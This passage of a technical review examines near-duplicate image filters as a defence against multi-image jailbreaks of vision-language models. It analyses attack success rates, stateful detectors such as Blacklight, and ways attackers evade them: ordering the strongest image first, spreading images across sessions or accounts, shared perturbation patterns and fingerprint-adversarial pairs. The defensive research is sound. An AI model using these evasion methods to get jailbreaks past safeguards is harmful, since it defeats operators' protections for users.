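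Another figure in the paper plots attack success on MiniGPT-4 against the number of images, from zero to ten, in four scenarios. The curves nearly level off at five images for illegal activity and hate speech, and near nine for legal opinion and financial advice. Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the images were optimised, but their conclusion about which scenarios need more images is the opposite of what the curves show.

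The table of queries and images suggests a simpler explanation, at least for why the curves flatten. Financial advice reached 100% under the full attack, so there were no queries left to break. Illegal activity reached only 70%. If five equally strong, independent images had produced that 70% on equally difficult queries, each would have had a success rate of about 21%, and ten would have reached 91%. The curve didn't keep rising at that rate. Either the remaining queries were close to unbreakable, or the later images broke mostly what the earlier ones had already broken, or the later images were weak.

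Under all three possibilities, if success levels off at five images, a filter that cuts the number of adversarial images from ten to five barely lowers the attack's success rate. Any further benefit has to come from removing some of the remaining five. This assumes that the published rates are any-image rates, but Hao and colleagues' formulas don't make clear whether they are.

### A lower average with some queries fully exposed

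If the filter keeps only image B, the average over the ten queries in the first table drops from 100% to 40%. Queries 1 to 4, 9 and 10 are now safe from this set, but queries 5 to 8 are as exposed as before, so the filter does not hinder an attacker who wants the answer to query 6.

The success rate weights all queries equally, but attackers usually want something in particular. An attacker who also knows which image suits their query can send it first, and a filter that keeps the first image will pass it. For such an attacker, the relevant rate after filtering is still $U$. The drop to $S_k$ applies to attackers who have to guess which image will work, or who use one image for every query.

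There is also a lower limit, given by the queries that every image breaks:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_k s_{ik}, \qquad L \le S_k \le U$$

A filter that leaves one image of the set can't bring the success rate below $L$, whichever image it leaves. If four images each have an independent 0.4 chance of breaking any given query, all four break the same query only 2.6% of the time. If the chance is 0.8 for half the queries and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.4, but all four break the same query 20% of the time. Queries that every image breaks need a different defence, such as cleaning the surviving image or refusing the request. Readers can identify these queries from the table but not from an average, so a defence evaluation should publish results query by query.

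The 22.99% reduction that Hao and colleagues report for their filter is an average in this sense. It could come from a modest improvement on every query, or from complete protection on some queries and none on the rest.

### How success grows over repeated attempts

Researchers have studied the same averages for repeated jailbreaks, with many more attempts. Most of this work concerns text, and the attempts are usually random variants of one request, but the same mathematics applies if each image counts as an attempt.

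For a single query, the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail shrinks exponentially with $k$. But Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that average success over many queries improved much more slowly, roughly as a power law, with the negative logarithm of the success rate falling in proportion to $k^{-b}$. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed that study's data, on 159 harmful requests to several commercial and open models, and found that each query did follow the exponential. The average improved slowly because a small share of queries had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Llama 3 8B had no such group. Every query to it succeeded within the allowed attempts, and its average rose faster than a power law.

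This is the effect of difficulty from the earlier example on a larger scale. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the success rate after $N$ attempts is then approximately

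$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The average success chance on one attempt is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.6$ it is 0.4 again, but most queries are either very easy or very hard. The exact Beta calculation gives 63% after four attempts, between the 87% and 50% of the two simpler cases. Feng and colleagues find that common attacks often have $\alpha$ below 1, which implies many queries close to unbreakable on any one attempt.

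In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text was less successful on the first attempt than a trained attack called ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM, according to one of the two judges. A filter that reduces the number of attempts can therefore change which attack an operator should worry about most.

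Feng and colleagues also used 100 attempts per query to predict success after 1,000. A simple method took each query's observed success rate as exact, so it treated a query with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, which is often wrong. Its predictions were off by 12 points on average and were never too high, while the Beta method's were off by 1.7 points. With four or ten images, a run of failed attempts is much weaker evidence still that a query is safe, so an operator should be slow to call it safe.

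*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In its model of repeated attacks, the exponent changes as attempts accumulate, because the hardest queries thin out faster than a Beta distribution predicts. This disagreement matters more for forecasts over thousands of attempts than for a filter choosing between one image and twenty.

Biroli's way of splitting up the randomness is more useful here. It separates the variation between queries, between variants of one query and between repeated answers to one variant. With $N$ variants and $M$ answers to each, the success rate is

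$$\mathrm{ASR@}(N,M) = \Big\langle 1 - \big[\langle (1-p_{b,a})^M \rangle_a\big]^N \Big\rangle_b$$

where $p_{b,a}$ is the chance that variant $a$ of query $b$ succeeds on one answer, and the angle brackets are averages over variants and over queries. Cutting a set of images to one sets $N$ to 1 but leaves $M$ alone. For hard queries and only a few answers per variant, Biroli finds that success depends almost entirely on the product $NM$, so an extra answer is worth about as much as an extra variant. If images behave in the same way, a filter against such queries has to come with a limit on repeated questions.

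Biroli also fitted the model to five open text models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which gives an idea of how much difficulty varies between queries. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fit implies that a typical query breaks on about 1.2% of attempts, one that is a standard deviation easier on 7%, and one that is a standard deviation harder on 0.2%. After 100 attempts, those chances become 71%, nearly 100% and 19%. Difficulty varies much less for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where one standard deviation changes the chance per attempt by less than a factor of two. These figures only illustrate the effect and don't estimate it for image attacks, because they come from small text models and the strength of the random changes was set so that attempts succeeded a few per cent of the time.

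An attacker who *chooses* images to complement one another, instead of using random variants, could do better than independent attempts would, as the 100% in the first table shows. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured this effect with different versions of two text attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 queries. Their "Union Coverage" is the same quantity as $U$, with versions in place of images. The last column below, calculated from their published rates, shows what $U$ would be if success with one version were independent of success with another.

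| Attack and model | Versions | Best single version | Any version | Any version if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 3 | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 85% | 96% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 43% | 64% |

(The PAIR rows are for its longest setting.) Trying every version breaks many more queries than using only the best one, and Maple and colleagues conclude that the versions are complementary. They are, in that they break different queries. But each observed rate is below the rate expected if the versions were independent, so the versions overlap more than chance would produce, most clearly on Llama. Differences in query difficulty affect this overlap more than differences between versions do. Maple and colleagues ran each version only once per query, so it is hard to say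 how much of the gain comes from variety and how much from the extra tries.

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a vision-language model. In *JPRO*, they tested an automated attack on GPT-4o with 2,000 harmful questions, varying how many separate lines of attack it planned for each. With conversations of up to seven turns, one line succeeded on 22.5% of questions, three on 43.4%, five on 61.0% and seven on 61.3%. If the lines were independent and equally strong on every question, seven would have reached 83%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attack has a limited stock of tactics and that GPT-4o refuses absolutely on certain issues. The first would make the lines overlap and the second would make some questions harder than others, and both would slow the growth in success as lines are added. Success levelled off even though the system had instructions to make its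 lines of attack different from one another.

### Do images that look different break different queries?

A near-duplicate filter compares images by appearance or embeddings, but its benefit depends on which queries the images break. If similar images tended to break the same queries, an operator could estimate that overlap from the images' similarity.

Zhou and colleagues report two diversity scores for their attack. For the first, they collect the first five successful attacks on each harmful request, compute their CLIP embeddings and subtract the average cosine similarity from one. The result is 0.76, which corresponds to an average similarity of only 0.24. The second is the number of attempts needed to find five successful attacks whose pairwise similarities are all below 0.6, which averages 11.73. Both scores are the best among the attacks they compared.

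The score of 0.76 measures how much the successful attacks on a single request differ from one another. In the table, these attacks are cells in one row that all hold a 1. A high score therefore shows that very different inputs can break the same query, which is overlap. It doesn't measure whether an image that breaks one query fails on another, so it isn't evidence that the attacks cover different queries. The attack also makes new inputs for each request, so there are no shared columns to compare.

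*PHANTOM* (2026), a large dataset of attacks on vision-language models, also suggests that different photographs can break the same queries. Some of its adversarial images are universal (not tied to one query), so users of the dataset can pair them with other queries to create more working attacks. Some of these pairings may need discarding, so the images probably still differ somewhat in which queries they break.

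Part of an image's effect may not depend on its content. Hao and colleagues report that adding a blank image to the question considerably raised attack success on two open models. An unrelated picture added a little more, and a picture matching the scenario added the most. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines this effect in 17 open models, using blank canvases and ordinary, unoptimised photographs. To the extent that any picture works, all columns of the table share the same successes, and a filter that leaves one picture in place does not remove that part of the effect. However, in the control that Chen and colleagues ran on GPT-4o, an unrelated picture did not raise success.

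In other results from Hao and colleagues' paper, appearance mattered more. Pictures made for one scenario often worked in a related one, such as illegal activity and malware, or fraud and legal opinion, but pictures made for the pornography scenario hardly worked anywhere else. So pictures with very different content can break different queries, although how closely two scenarios are related seems to matter more than whether their pictures look alike. Within the Fraud scenario, however, altered versions of a picture succeeded on different questions despite their similarity. This favours near-duplicate filters as a defence, because they can recognise such versions.

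Research on text attacks gives similar reasons for caution. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that pushing embeddings apart does not necessarily produce different attack styles or risk categories. *OpenRT* (2026), a framework for testing multimodal models, finds no consistent relation between an attack's diversity score and its success. Against GPT-5.2, one attack with a diversity of 0.174 succeeded on 97.5% of queries, while a high-diversity attack succeeded on 11.0%. *OpenRT* compares the average success of whole attacks, so its results don't show whether two images from one attack break the same queries.

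The direct test needs the full table, with several answers per cell. For each pair of images, a researcher would compare the cosine similarity of their embeddings with the proportion of broken queries they have in common. If similar images broke the same queries, a near-duplicate filter would remove mostly redundant attempts and help little. The filter would help most in the less intuitive case, where similar images break different queries.

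## Removing near-duplicate images

A near-duplicate filter drops any image that is too similar to one it has already processed. It is suited to stopping attacks that try similar images one after another, and it doesn't need to recognise harmful content. Researchers have studied the idea on image classifiers since 2019, but most of the evidence for vision-language models comes from one short experiment.

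### Fingerprint, comparison, threshold, memory

For each new image $x$, the filter computes a fingerprint $h(x)$, a compact description of the image. It then measures the distance $d$ between $h(x)$ and every fingerprint $q$ in its memory $Q$, and keeps the image only if

$$\min_{q \in Q} d(h(x), q) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. With cosine similarity, the filter keeps the image if the highest value is below the threshold. Finally the filter updates its memory, and the next image goes through the same steps.

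The simplest way to find near-duplicates is to compare images pixel by pixel. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give two reasons against it. A slight shift or rotation changes many pixel values, so two images that look the same can be scored as very different. The operator also has to store a full copy of every upload, which takes space and puts users' privacy at risk. Pixel comparison is slow too, and in *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) needed 23 minutes to compare one small image with a million earlier ones.

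An ordinary file hash is short and quick to look up, but it changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture does. One simple version shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than average, which gives 64 bits. The distance between two pictures is the number of bits that differ. An embedding can tolerate larger changes, such as rotation, if its encoder was trained to, but computing it means running every upload through a neural network.

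Suppose a filter uses a perceptual hash of only eight bits and drops any picture within two bits of a stored one. The teenager with the plant-identification app uploads four pictures:

| Arrival | Picture | Fingerprint | Bits different from 1 | from 2 | from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dandelion | 10110010 | | | |
| 2 | Same photograph, brighter | 10110111 | 2 | | |
| 3 | Oak leaf | 01101001 | 6 | 6 | |
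| 4 | Brighter copy, slightly cropped | 11110111 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The memory is empty when picture 1 arrives, so the filter keeps the picture and stores its fingerprint. It drops picture 2, which is two bits away from picture 1, and keeps the oak leaf. The result for picture 4 depends on which fingerprints the filter stores. If it stores fingerprints only for the pictures it keeps, the nearest match is picture 1, three bits away, and a second dandelion gets through. If it also stores the fingerprints of dropped pictures, picture 2 is one bit away and the filter drops picture 4.

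Storing every picture, including the dropped ones, catches more variants, but the filter can then drop a picture because it resembles one that was itself dropped. Each frame from a fixed camera resembles the one before, so the filter could drop all the footage after the first frame, even if a car has driven into view. Storing only the kept pictures avoids this but makes the result depend on the order in which pictures arrive. If picture 2 had come first, the filter would have dropped both other dandelions.

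### Experience with image classifiers

Chen, Carlini and Wagner introduced this approach as stateful detection, which relies on a record of earlier inputs. They wanted to protect image classifiers from attackers who submit thousands of slightly different pictures and use the answers to work out the next change. For each account, their detector stored embeddings of recent submissions and averaged the distance from a new picture to its 50 nearest neighbours. The detector treated a low average as a sign of attack. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger it.

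Two existing attacks still succeeded every time against this detector, but one triggered an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377. If the service closes an account at each detection, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to make one adversarial image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore measured the defence by the number of accounts an attack would use.

Li and colleagues assumed that attackers have many accounts, so Blacklight compares each picture with the submissions of all users. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, hashes many short overlapping runs of pixels together with a secret value, and keeps 50 of the hashes as the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match those of an earlier picture, Blacklight rejects the new one. None of five attacks succeeded within 100,000 submissions on any of four classification tasks, and Blacklight usually detected an attack by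 the seventh picture. Li and colleagues also tested the 2019 detector on one of these tasks. It cleared its memory after every detection and caught fewer than 2% of the attack pictures, and attackers who carried on after detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Later research was less encouraging. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging harmless users. *AdvQDet* (2024), which proposes its own detector, judges that all existing detectors balance the two poorly.

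Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) try to improve that balance in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. They point out that a detector that measures only similarity can mistake stills from a surveillance camera for an attack, so theirs also checks how the class probabilities change over time. An attacker chooses each picture based on the classifier's earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in those probabilities that ordinary video frames should not produce. They report a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another leading detector. A vision-language model answers in text and gives no class probabilities, so an operator would need a substitute for this test.

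In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar defence for language models, which groups similar text requests from all users. Because harmless users also send similar requests, a second language model reads a sample from each group that reaches five members and can block the whole group. An attack succeeded if it got a harmful request past the defence, regardless of how the protected model would then answer. The defence reduced the success rate of one existing attack from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%, but attacks that the researchers adapted to it succeeded up to 100% of the time.

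These results don't apply directly to a set of adversarial images. The attacks on classifiers are searches, in which most images are only probes. Rejecting a probe denies the attacker the answer needed for the next step, so a detector can miss the first few with little harm. In a multi-image attack on a vision-language model, every image may be a finished attempt, and the first one through may be enough. The 2019 detector could not react before the fiftieth image, which is far too late for a set of ten. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also say that their method cannot detect attacks prepared offline. Hao and colleagues prepared their images this way, making them on MiniGPT-4 before using them against commercial models.

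### The test on MiniGPT-4

Hao and colleagues' filter removes any image that is highly similar to an earlier one before the set reaches the model. They tested it on MiniGPT-4 against their own attack, which sends altered versions of one starting picture that suits the scenario. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 32/255, so two versions can differ by at most 64/255 at any point.

The 22.99% reduction they report could be in points or relative, but other parts of the paper suggest which. Four other differences in its text can be recomputed from its tables: 34.37%, 12.77%, 55.70% and 16.43%. All four are differences in points, written with a percent sign. (A fifth, 0.85% for government decisions, fits neither reading.) The paper also plots results with and without the filter for all 13 scenarios. Only the figure that motivates the filter is about Fraud alone. The most likely meaning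 is therefore that the average over all scenarios fell by 22.99 points, to about 54.8%. The other readings would give different results:

| Reading | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios, points | 77.75% | 54.8% |
| All scenarios, relative | 77.75% | 59.9% |
| Fraud only, points | 50.67% | 27.7% |
| Fraud only, relative | 50.67% | 39.0% |

Even 54.8% is higher than the 43.4% of the earlier image attack, which faced no filter. The filter removed about half of the 45 points that the multi-image attack had added to the plain-text rate (or two fifths, if the reduction is relative). Hao and colleagues write that the filter turns the attack back into a single-image attack. If so, most of what remains above the plain-text rate comes from the one image that got through.

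The average also mixes different kinds of success. For legal, financial and health advice, the judge mainly checked whether the answer had a disclaimer or risk warning. For political lobbying and government decisions, it mainly checked whether the model avoided political topics. A lower rate in the three advice scenarios could simply mean that the model more often told the user to consult a professional. The chart has no printed values, so readers can't calculate the average for the other eight scenarios.

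Hao and colleagues also don't name the similarity measure or the threshold, and they don't report how many images the filter removed, in what order the images arrived, or when the memory was cleared. The choice of measure could matter a good deal. Li and colleagues, for example, ran their main tests with a budget of 0.05 of the pixel range, or about 13/255, so their results don't show how well the same fingerprint would match images altered by up to 32/255. Hao and colleagues don't report how many harmless images were lost or the accuracy on ordinary tasks with several pictures. They also give no results with the filter for LLaVA-2 or the three commercial models they attacked, or for an attacker who knows about the filter.

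MiniGPT-4 also dates from 2023. Newer models have different safety training and handle multiple images differently, so the filter may not protect them to the same degree. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated the result. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) sorts defences for vision-language models into those that vary the prompt, evaluate the response or fine-tune the model. A near-duplicate filter fits none of these groups.

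### Four premises

The argument for the filter can be written as four premises:

1. All the attacker's images reach one filter with a shared memory.
2. The filter lets through only one image from each group of similar images.
3. That image is no better for the attacker than the average image in its group.
4. One image breaks fewer queries than the whole set.

If all four are true, attack success falls from the any-image rate to the average single-image rate.

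Hao and colleagues' formula for their attack sends each image to the model in a separate call, so a filter that compares only the images within one call would have nothing to compare. The filter needs a memory that lasts from call to call. In the experiment, this memory probably started afresh with each query. The attack appears to use the same images for all queries in a scenario, so if the memory had persisted between queries, the filter would have dropped every image after the first query, and success should have fallen close to the plain-text rate of 32.7%. The reported rate is far higher.

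An operator can't easily do the same, because nothing in the traffic marks where one harmful request ends and the next begins. If the filter compares images only within a session, an attacker can avoid it by starting a new session for each image. If it remembers images for longer, it also has to allow for legitimate repeats. Many applications resend the whole conversation, including images, with every new message, and a filter that treated these as new uploads would remove the photograph a user is still asking about.

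Li and colleagues suggest clearing the memory every day or two, which weakens the defence less against a search than against finished images. The fastest of their five attacks took 1,092 resets, so they calculated that it would need about three years if the attacker waited for the next daily reset after each rejection. An attacker with ten finished images would need ten days.

Whether only one image from a group of near-duplicates gets through depends on the threshold and the update rule, as the dandelion example showed. Versions of a single starting picture are the easiest to filter because they share nearly all their visible content. If an attacker starts from several different pictures, each produces its own group, and one image from each group gets through.

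The weakest premise is that the surviving image will be of average strength, because the sender can put the strongest image first so that it is the one kept. If three similar images have single-image success rates of 60%, 30% and 30%, the average is 40%, but an attacker who puts the strongest first still gets 60%. The attacker has to know which image is strongest, though, and Hao and colleagues found that the score used to optimise an image doesn't reliably predict how well it works. An attacker with a copy of the model can instead test all the images in private. Against a closed model, the attacker has to guess, or hope that the ranking on an open model carries over.

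The fall in the number of queries broken on MiniGPT-4 is consistent with this premise, but it doesn't show that the removed images would have broken *different* queries. The filter may simply have reduced the number of attempts, and Hao and colleagues don't report a control that gives the surviving image as many attempts as the full set had.

### Other rules for what gets through

A filter could keep a random image from each group instead of the first. In the example with three images, the expected success rate would then be 40%, whatever order the attacker chose. But the filter needs the whole group before it can choose. This works for thirty lookalikes in one request, but not for thirty requests in a row, because the model answers the first before the second arrives. The choice must also stay the same if the same group is sent again. Otherwise, an attacker who sends the same ten images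 ten times can expect about six or seven different ones to get through. The filter may also keep a harmless user's blurred photograph and drop the sharp one.

Dropping every image in a group of near-duplicates, instead of keeping one, leaves the attacker with no image. But it is a serious problem for users who have a good reason to send similar pictures, such as X-rays from before and after treatment, two versions of a chart, or consecutive screenshots of a fault. Keeping only one of two pictures already makes a comparison impossible, and dropping both leaves the model with nothing to describe. In either case, the application should at least tell the user that pictures were removed, because a model that receives one picture and a question about two may answer as if it had both.

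Dropping whole groups also lets outsiders remove other people's pictures. On a shopping page with photographs from several sellers, one seller could post a near-copy of a competitor's bicycle photograph, and the filter would discard both. Sabolić and colleagues showed a related problem in text, where an attacker can get a topic blocked for harmless users. A gentler rule would check groups of similar images more closely, as their defence does with its second model, but this requires an extra model call and adds another component that can make mistakes.

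The defender must also choose whose images to compare. Keeping a separate record of each account's images links uploads from different sessions without linking strangers who happen to upload the same picture. How well this works depends on how hard it is to get accounts. The searches that Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested would have used up 288 accounts or more, but an attacker with ten finished images needs only one account per image. Requiring a payment card for each account may deter a casual attacker, but requiring only an email address will deter almost no one.

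A memory shared by all accounts closes this gap and needs only modest computing resources. Li and colleagues estimate that fingerprints for a million pictures take up about 2 gigabytes, and that Blacklight can check a new picture against 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds. False alarms are a bigger problem, because thousands of people may upload the same meme, product photograph or school worksheet on the same day. Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate below 0.1%, but they used standard collections of test images, which contain far fewer repeats than real users' uploads. They also preferred rejecting individual pictures to banning accounts, so that a false alarm would do less harm.

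Even a memory shared by all accounts covers only one company's traffic. An attacker can take the next image to another product built on the same model, where the filter has no record of the first. The model's provider could compare images across all its customers, but it would have to keep fingerprints of every image their users send.

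## Where similarity fails as a signal

A near-duplicate filter relies on the assumptions that an attacker's images resemble one another and that a harmless user's images don't. The attack that Hao and colleagues filtered fits the first assumption because all its images are versions of one picture. Other attacks use pictures with little in common, and many ordinary requests contain nearly identical pictures.

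### One pattern on different pictures

*LAMP* (Ishmam et al., AAAI 2026) describes an attack that uses universal perturbations, fixed patterns of small pixel changes that an attacker can add to any picture. Ishmam and colleagues prepared the patterns on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, then tested them on that model and six others with five sets of multi-image questions. The average success rate was 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attack in each case.

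The study counts a wrong answer as a successful attack, so chance alone can produce a high success rate. On one of the paper's examples, which has three options, random guessing would be wrong two-thirds of the time. The 19.5-point lead over earlier attacks is therefore more informative than the 75.8% success rate.

The attacker doesn't have to alter every image. Ishmam and colleagues' attack was much more successful when they altered two images instead of one, but altering more than two hardly increased its success further. They attribute this to the altered images' influence on the clean ones.

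The altered images can show completely different things, and the shared pattern barely makes them more alike. Suppose two unrelated pictures have a cosine similarity of 0 once each picture's average brightness is subtracted, and their pixel values typically lie 60 steps (out of 255) from that average. An attacker adds the same pattern to both, 12 steps up or down at every pixel. If the pattern is unrelated to either picture, their similarity becomes about

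$$\frac{12^2}{60^2 + 12^2} = \frac{144}{3744} \approx 0.04$$

No sensible threshold would treat these pictures as near-duplicates. An encoder might register the pattern more strongly than a pixel comparison does, but Ishmam and colleagues designed the attack around the language model, not the image encoder. A detector trained to find the pattern might work, but that would be a different defence. Requests split across dissimilar images get past a similarity filter just as easily.

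Ishmam and colleagues also tested the attack against two defences, using Mantis-CLIP and the 217 questions of the Mantis-Eval benchmark. The paper cites the defences without naming them in the text, but its reference list identifies them as Random Noise Defense and Blacklight. The attack's success rate was 73.43% with no defence, 70.23% with the first and 69.21% with the second. With 217 questions the margin of error is about 6 points, so both drops could be due to chance.

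Both defences were designed for a different attack, in which the attacker searches for an adversarial image by submitting many similar pictures and comparing the answers. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) proposes adding a little random noise to every input, which makes these comparisons misleading. The noise must be small to avoid changing the model's ordinary answers, so it probably leaves a finished perturbation largely intact. Blacklight, the detector by Li and colleagues, needs a run of similar submissions. Ishmam and colleagues prepared their patterns on an open model and then added them to different pictures, so there was no such run for Blacklight to detect.

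In the same table, Blacklight appears to do better against an earlier attack, which succeeded only 20.21% of the time. But the main text and the appendix attribute identical results to two different earlier attacks, so at least one label is probably wrong, and it's hard to conclude much from that row.

### Lookalikes in a single prompt

Even when an attacker's images resemble one another, removing them may not achieve much. *DMN* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two earlier jailbreaks on 750 harmful requests and ten models. HADES, which sends one picture related to the request, had an average attack success rate of 4.53%, while VideoJail, which sends nearly identical frames from a related video, had a rate of 8.77%.

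Most of that difference comes from one model, Qwen3-VL-plus, on which the single picture succeeded 8.40% of the time and the frames 41.73%. Across the other nine models, the picture averaged 4.1% and the frames 5.1%, and the picture did better on two of them. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra frames help little if they only repeat the same information. That seems right for most of these models, but it isn't a safe assumption for an operator who uses Qwen3-VL-plus.

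HADES and VideoJail also make their pictures in different ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra frames. A second test comes closer. Xu and colleagues took two single-image attacks, FigStep and CS-DJ, and put the same image into the prompt 1, 10 or 20 times:

| Attack | 1 copy | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 20.22% | 20.14% | 20.36% |
| CS-DJ | 30.18% | 31.74% | 31.60% |

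Each rate is an average over 500 requests and ten models, and even the largest change, 1.56 points, could be chance. Blank images also made little difference. When Xu and colleagues added about 19 of them to plain-text requests, the attack success rate rose from 7.32% to 7.68%. Hao and colleagues had found that a single blank image considerably raised the success rate on two open models, so the effect appears to vary a lot between models.

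Exact copies are an extreme case because they add nothing new, but different versions of a picture might still reinforce one another in a prompt, as the patterns in *LAMP* do.

None of this makes it harmless to let an attacker try variants in turn, because every separate prompt gives the attacker another chance. If each of ten separate attempts had an independent 4.53% chance on every request, at least one attempt would succeed on

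$$1 - (1 - 0.0453)^{10} \approx 37\%$$

of requests. The real figure would be lower, because some requests are harder than others, but it could still be well above the 8.77% for frames sent together. A filter that compares pictures only within a prompt would thus remove frames that mostly add little, and miss the repeated attempts entirely.

### Harmless near-duplicates

People often send similar pictures, like the X-rays and screenshots mentioned earlier, because they want to know about the small difference between them. Someone with a video may want to know which frame shows the ball crossing the line.

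A spot-the-difference puzzle might have two pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels that are identical except that one lacks a 30-by-30-pixel bird. The simple perceptual hash described earlier shrinks each picture to 8 by 8 squares, so each square averages 15,625 pixels. The bird covers 900 pixels, or less than 6% of a square. The two fingerprints will probably be identical or differ by a bit or two, and the filter will drop one of the pictures. A hash this coarse ignores large changes to a few pixels, such as the missing bird, as well as the slight changes a perturbation makes to many pixels.

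Lee, Fang and Chang measured how often such sequences cause false alarms. They tested Blacklight and their own two-stage detector on four types of sequence, with 100 sequences per type and 50 pictures per sequence. The first number in each cell below is for CIFAR10 (small pictures) and the second is for ImageNet (larger pictures).

| Sequences flagged, out of 100 | Blacklight, usual settings | Blacklight, tuned | Two-stage detector |
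|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100, 100 | 53, 41 | 100, 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0, 18 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One picture with random noise added | 97, 76 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Stills from a camera | 100, 96 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With its usual settings, Blacklight flagged almost every sequence of camera stills. When Lee, Fang and Chang tuned it to avoid all false alarms, it missed about half of the attacks.

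The two-stage detector made no mistakes here because it also checks the classifier's probabilities. But it can't easily protect a vision-language model from finished images. The second stage starts only after 15 similar pictures, so an attacker with ten would never trigger it. Finished images also don't depend on the model's earlier answers, so they may not produce the pattern this stage looks for.

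These are counts of false alarms. An operator would also want to know how much accuracy a model loses when a filter drops frames or images. The studies of stateful detectors can't measure this loss because their classifiers process each picture separately, without comparing it to others. As of late 2026, there seem to be no published measurements of it for near-duplicate filters on vision-language models.

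A rough estimate is possible. If a share $s$ of questions depends on comparing near-duplicates, and accuracy on those questions is $a_2$ with both pictures and $a_1$ with one, the overall loss is

$$s\,(a_2 - a_1)$$

Suppose 10% of questions ask the model to compare two pictures, and it answers 80% of them correctly when it sees both but has to guess among three options when it sees only one. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.33), or 4.7 points, which may look tolerable in a report even though accuracy on the comparison questions has dropped by 47 points. A researcher could measure the real loss by running a video benchmark with and without the filter, with no attack in either case. One option is MVBench, from which Ishmam and colleagues used 4,000 questions.

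### When attacks are rare

False alarms matter more when few requests are hostile. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are hostile, and its filter catches 90% of the hostile ones and alters 2% of the harmless ones. It catches 90 attacks and alters 0.02 × 999,900 ≈ 20,000 harmless requests. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are hostile, $t$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it alters, the proportion of altered requests that are hostile is

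$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here, 0.45% of the altered requests are hostile, or about one in 223. For half of them to be hostile, $f$ would have to fall to 0.009%, or one harmless request in about 11,000. Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate of just under 0.1% for Blacklight on standard test images. That rate would still affect up to 1,000 harmless requests.

Whether 20,000 mistakes is too many depends on what the filter does when it flags something. If it only triggers a second, more careful check, the service runs 2% more checks, which may take little extra compute. If it closes accounts, 20,000 mistakes would do serious harm. Dropping a picture is somewhere in between, since a user who sent nine photographs of the same receipt loses nothing if one is dropped.

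The false alarms, which affect 2% of harmless requests, are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If only 5% of harmless requests contain similar pictures, and all the false alarms come from that group, the filter alters 40% of the requests in it. People who often send similar pictures, such as radiologists, might find the service useless even if most customers never notice the filter.

The filter may also prevent fewer successful attacks than the number of hostile requests it catches, because some would have failed anyway. If it catches 90 and 30% of those would have succeeded, it prevents at most 27 successful attacks, and fewer if one image from each set still gets through.

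The term "false positive rate" can obscure this problem because its meaning varies. Lee, Fang and Chang define it in one place as the share of harmless pictures that their detector flags, and in another as the share of flagged pictures that are harmless. In the example above, the first is 2% and the second is 99.6%.

### Evading the fingerprint

Comparing fingerprints is a shortcut, and the result can disagree with a comparison of the whole pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang define this disagreement precisely. Let $D$ be the distance the defender cares about and $\tilde D$ the distance that the fingerprints measure. A pair of pictures $x$ and $x'$ is an $(\epsilon, \delta)$-adversarial example if

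$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde D(x, x') \ge \delta$$

A similarity filter can treat two nearly identical pictures as unrelated. Lee, Fang and Chang found such pairs for Blacklight and used them to evade it.

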